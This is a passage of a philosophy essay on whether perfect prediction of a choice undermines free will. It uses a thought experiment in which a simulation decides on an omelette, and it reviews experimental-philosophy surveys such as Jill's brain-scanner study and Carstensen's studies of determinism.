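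Tononi and colleagues can answer that behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness. They point out that losing the cerebellum has no direct effect on consciousness, although it has far more neurons than the cortex, and that under anaesthesia the parts of the cortex stop influencing one another effectively. But a functionalist can explain these findings too, because the cerebellum does a different job from the cortex and anaesthesia changes what the cortex does. The theory also makes authorship of a decision depend on how the machine is wired. Tononi and colleagues leave aside computers built like brains, so the same simulation of John might make a decision on one machine and only predict it on another.

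Their view has a further tension. They think a choice that takes a few seconds can be free even if it is determined, but that we are responsible for the long-run effects of our actions only because the world is not deterministic. If a choice can be free when only one future is possible, it is hard to see why responsibility for its later effects should require more than one.

### Who decided on the omelette

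If Tononi and colleagues are right about digital computers, nobody in the safe made a decision, so John is the only one who did. If the functionalists are right instead, a second John in the safe decides on the omelette at four in the morning, and the John in the kitchen decides on it at eight. Is the John in the kitchen then any less the author of his decision?

The simulation does not seem to make the agent's decision. In the example, it ran inside a locked safe, so it had no effect on him. He reached for the maple syrup because he remembered his wife. The simulation got to the same choice sooner, but a student who solves a problem independently has still solved it even if another student finishes first.

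Unlike the students, who could have reached different answers, the two Johns were bound to agree. Incompatibilists such as Kane will say that neither John is the ultimate source of the omelette if the distant past determined what he would do, but they would say the same if nobody had scanned his home. Computational sourcehood does not answer their objection, because a process can have that property even if earlier events fixed every step.

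Krumm and Müller could add that John also made the decision in the safe, since they identify him with structures present in both the kitchen and the safe. But we can call the John in the kitchen the author of the decision without accepting this, and it becomes hard to accept once the two Johns have different experiences. If the scientists keep the simulation running and give the simulated John terrible news, the two will soon want different things, and it would be unfair to blame either for what the other does next.

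John's authorship would be in doubt if the safe were *not* sealed. Suppose a cable ran from the computer to a device in his brain that made him choose whatever the simulated John had chosen. The deliberation in the safe would then cause him to choose the omelette, and his own thinking in the kitchen would make no difference. Lloyd's suggestion that you let the simulation make all your decisions comes close to this. You would still be the author of your decision to hand them over, and you could take them back at any time. But until you did, the computer would weigh your reasons for you, even if it took longer than you would have.

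## What people judge when choices are perfectly predicted

The fast-simulation argument appeals partly because people expect that anyone who saw such a machine at work would stop believing in free will. In his book *Free Will* (2012), the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris asks readers to imagine a perfect scanner that detects and interprets the subtlest changes in their brains. He concludes that you would still feel free, but that this feeling would be "an illusion" if another person could announce your thoughts and actions before they happened. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias quotes this conclusion in *Obama's BRAIN and Free Will* (2015).

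Harris also calls a person a "biochemical puppet". The biologist Jerry Coyne wrote in *USA Today* that we are puppets "performing scripted parts written by the laws of physics" (according to *Eddy Nahmias*, Why Evolution Is True, 2012). Whether a predictable person is a puppet is a philosophical question, but several researchers have asked people whether they think so.

### Jill's month under the scanner

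Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, wrote a short story about a scanner like Harris's. Jill agrees to wear a lightweight cap for a month. Neuroscientists use her brain activity to predict every decision she makes, with 100 per cent accuracy, before she is aware of making it. On election day they see that she is about to vote for Smith for president and Green for governor, and she does. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. They cannot alter her brain activity, and they do not tell her their predictions. If they did, she could make some of them false.

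*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, by Nahmias and Thompson, gives detailed figures for one version of the study. They analysed the answers of 122 students at Georgia State University, after excluding 25 others who failed simple checks. The students rated each statement on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Jill voted for governor of her own free will | 91% |
| Jill was responsible for how she voted for governor | 90.2% |
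| What Jill did during the experiment was up to her | 86.9% |
| Jill's reasons had no effect on what she did | 21.4% |
| If this technology existed, people would not have free will | 12.3% |
| If this technology existed, people would not truly deserve blame | 11.5% |

The students did not dismiss the scanner as a fantasy, since 80 per cent thought it could exist one day. (Nahmias himself thinks it could not, because no machine could calculate a complicated deliberation faster than the brain carries it out.)

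In another version, which 166 people read, the neuroscientists could also change Jill's decisions without her noticing. When they did so, 80.2 per cent said that she lacked free will and 74.3 per cent that she was not responsible. People's judgements of Jill's freedom therefore depended on whether someone changed her decisions or merely predicted them.

These readers also judged a case in which the scientists could have changed Jill's decision but left it alone, like Frankfurt's Black when his device stays off. In this case, 74.3 per cent agreed that Jill voted of her own free will, compared with 91 per cent when the scientists could not change her decision. The possibility of interference therefore made some people doubt her freedom, though most agreed with Frankfurt that an unused device does not excuse anyone.

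Nahmias and Thompson explain the pattern by what they call causal competition, in which people hesitate to hold someone responsible if they think something other than her reasons fully caused her action. People who read about Jill apparently assumed that the scanner was detecting her reasons at work in her brain. If so, they were distinguishing causes that include a person's thinking from causes that bypass it, such as Bob's blood sugar in the earlier example.

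### A soul, or an open future?

The students may have called Jill free because they had not fully accepted the story. The philosopher Joshua Knobe has suggested that people ordinarily believe in a self outside the chain of causes. Someone who pictured Jill's self this way could believe that it made her decisions, whatever the scanner detected.

Nahmias and Thompson found little sign of this. None of the students who doubted that the scanner was possible mentioned souls or non-physical minds, and most cited the brain's complexity, the cost, or moral and legal objections. In a separate sample of 330 Americans, 82 per cent agreed that each person has a non-physical essence, but only 30 per cent agreed that people without immaterial souls would lack free will. In one version of the story, Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter stressed that mental activity is physical. In another, they replaced the scanner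 with mindreaders and suggested that the mind is not physical. The pattern of answers was similar in both.

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, raised a different objection. They suspected that people assume free choices are undetermined and read this assumption into the story. They gave the original story to American adults online, and 94 per cent of those who read about prediction said that Jill chose freely. The researchers then asked whether she could have done something else. In a further experiment, Jill simply pressed a button with her left hand.

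| What people who called Jill's choice free also said | Voting | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|
| After the brain activity occurred, she could have acted differently | 69% | 24% |
| When she became aware of what she was going to do, she could have acted differently | 81% | 51% |
| When she became aware of it, she could have changed her mind | 84% | 62% |

Rose and colleagues count each of these answers as a mistake because they take perfect prediction to imply that Jill could not have done otherwise. But that is premise 3 of the fast-simulation argument, and a reader can reject it without misreading the story. Such a reader thinks that Jill could have voted for someone else, and that the scientists would then have been wrong. The story also describes her changing her mind at the last second, so it is unsurprising that 84 per cent thought she could have done so.

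People may have meant only that she could have voted differently if her brain activity had been different. Rose and colleagues tested this by asking whether someone with *exactly* the same brain activity could still have used the other hand. Average agreement was 5.23 out of 7 after the prediction story and 3.12 after the manipulation story, so many people did mean something stronger. But they may still have thought the scientists could have been wrong.

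The button story creates a further difficulty for Rose and colleagues. Of the people who read about prediction, 97 per cent said that Jill acted freely, but only about a quarter thought that she could have used her other hand once the brain activity had occurred. Most people therefore called her free without making the supposed mistake. Many of the same people said that she could have switched hands when she became aware of her decision, even though this happened after the brain activity. These answers do not clearly reflect any one theory of free will.

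The researchers' best evidence comes from a question that didn't use the word "could". They asked people to imagine that the universe was re-created exactly as it had been just before Jill decided, and to estimate the chance that she would press the button with her right hand. After the prediction story, 69 per cent gave a figure other than 0 or 100. Some of them may just have been unsure what would happen, since 48 per cent did the same after the manipulation story, in which the scientists controlled her hand. But the difference suggests that a fair number of people thought Jill's choice was undetermined.

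In 2015 Nahmias had already considered whether participants "just didn't get it". He thought this was probably true of some but not most, given their answers to the other questions. The experiments by Rose and colleagues weaken that reply. Jill's story doesn't show that people would still call her free if they fully accepted that the past had determined her vote.

This disagreement matters little for the fast-simulation argument, because on either view most people do not naturally conclude from a choice being predicted that the person had no alternative. Harris expected perfect prediction to make the feeling of freedom look like an illusion. If Rose and colleagues are right, people who read about perfect prediction still believed that Jill could have done otherwise, even in the strict sense.

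### When lunch had to happen

People respond quite differently to stories about determinism. Carstensen's doctoral thesis, *Freedom and Chance* (2021), described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including people's beliefs and desires, which in turn cause their decisions. In this universe, Louis decides to have French fries for lunch. If time went back repeatedly to the moment before his decision, it "had to happen" that he would choose the fries every time. Only 31.7 per cent of the 158 participants said free will was possible in this universe. In a universe where such decisions did not have to happen, 89.3 per cent said it was possible.

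Carstensen also checked whether people had understood the stories. About half thought that beliefs and desires had no effect on what Louis did, although the text said they did. Others thought he could have chosen differently with exactly the same past. After Carstensen discarded answers with these misunderstandings, only 50 answers about the deterministic universe were left, and 42 per cent of those allowed for free will. Of the 31 people who understood both stories they had read, 20 gave incompatibilist answers and seven gave compatibilist ones.

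Carstensen concludes that the ordinary idea of free will is incompatibilist, but the evidence is fairly weak. On a scale from −3 to 3, the 50 remaining answers averaged −0.5, which is close to neutral, and they varied too widely to rule out an even split. The 31 people who understood everything were a fifth of the sample and may not be typical of the rest.

Discarding so many answers may also have biased the result in the other direction. Gunnar Björnsson and Derk Pereboom have argued that people who deny that someone's beliefs affected his action may only mean that the beliefs were not its *ultimate* source. If so, Carstensen discarded some genuine incompatibilists. *Freedom From What?* (2022) is consistent with their argument, since it found that people who thought determinism ruled out freedom generally accepted that desires and decisions cause what we do.

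A second study by Carstensen, with 185 participants, compared dualists, who think the mind is a non-physical substance, with physicalists, who think everything is physical. Physicalists at first seemed less willing to allow for free will in a deterministic universe. But they were also more likely to assume that determinism stops thoughts from having effects, and once Carstensen corrected for this, the two groups no longer differed. Carstensen and three colleagues gave the same result in the title of a 2025 article, *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*. List cites the article to support his view that the common-sense idea of a free choice requires a "fork in the road".

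### How the wording changes the answer

People who read Jill's story read repeatedly that the scientists always predict correctly, but never that she *had to* vote for Green. Louis's story has no predictor, but they read repeatedly that his decision had to happen. A person could consistently say that Jill is free and Louis is not, because determinism is stipulated only in Louis's story. On that reading, the two sets of results do not conflict, and ordinary people distinguish prediction from determinism better than they are distinguished in the fast-simulation argument.

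This cannot be the whole explanation. *Surveying Freedom* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2005) described a supercomputer that perfectly predicts what a man will do from the state of the world, which comes much closer to determinism. Most people still gave compatibilist answers: 76 per cent when he did something blameworthy, 68 per cent when it was praiseworthy and 79 per cent when it was neutral, such as going jogging. But this wording also drew attention to a successful prediction.

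People's answers also depend on whether the question is about one person or everyone. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) asks readers to imagine a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, such as Mia having a bagel for breakfast, and then asks whether anyone there can *ever* be morally responsible for anything. Nahmias and Thompson report that in similar surveys in several cultures, most people gave the incompatibilist answer and only a quarter to a third disagreed. Those surveys contrasted the determined universe with one in which human decisions did not have to happen as they did. Nahmias and Thompson think the contrast led people to assume that decisions in the determined universe would happen whatever anyone thought.

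The wording of a deterministic story can also change people's judgments about free will. In a 2007 study by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran, people were more willing to attribute free will to someone when the story explained his actions by thoughts, desires and plans than when it explained them by chemical reactions and neural processes, although earlier events determined these causes in both versions. The word "biochemical" may therefore be part of why Harris's phrase "biochemical puppet" is persuasive.

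### What a majority can settle

Philosophers are less likely than survey participants to misunderstand determinism, and most of them think it leaves room for free will. In the 2020 PhilPeople survey, 59 per cent of 1,758 respondents endorsed compatibilism, and nearly all of those who did endorsed no other answer. But the question did not mention prediction, and a weak compatibilist in Aaronson's sense would give the same answer while denying that Jill was free when she wore the cap.

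Surveys can test claims about what people believe or what they mean by "free will". If people's ordinary idea of free will allows for perfect prediction, a scanner's predictions alone could not show that this idea is an illusion. Harris would need a further argument that people *ought* to find free will and perfect prediction incompatible. Carstensen similarly thinks compatibilists should explain why they use the name "free will" for something that most people would call unfree once they understood determinism.

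Majority opinion can't settle whether Jill was able to vote for someone else. That depends on what the ability requires and whether she had it, and people who have just read four paragraphs about a brain scanner have no special knowledge of either. They were also judging a stranger's choice between two invented candidates, rather than a choice of their own. Lloyd found it demoralizing to think that a computer might work out *your* decision before you did, and someone who had worn the cap for a year might well feel the same, even if she still agreed that everything she did was up to her.
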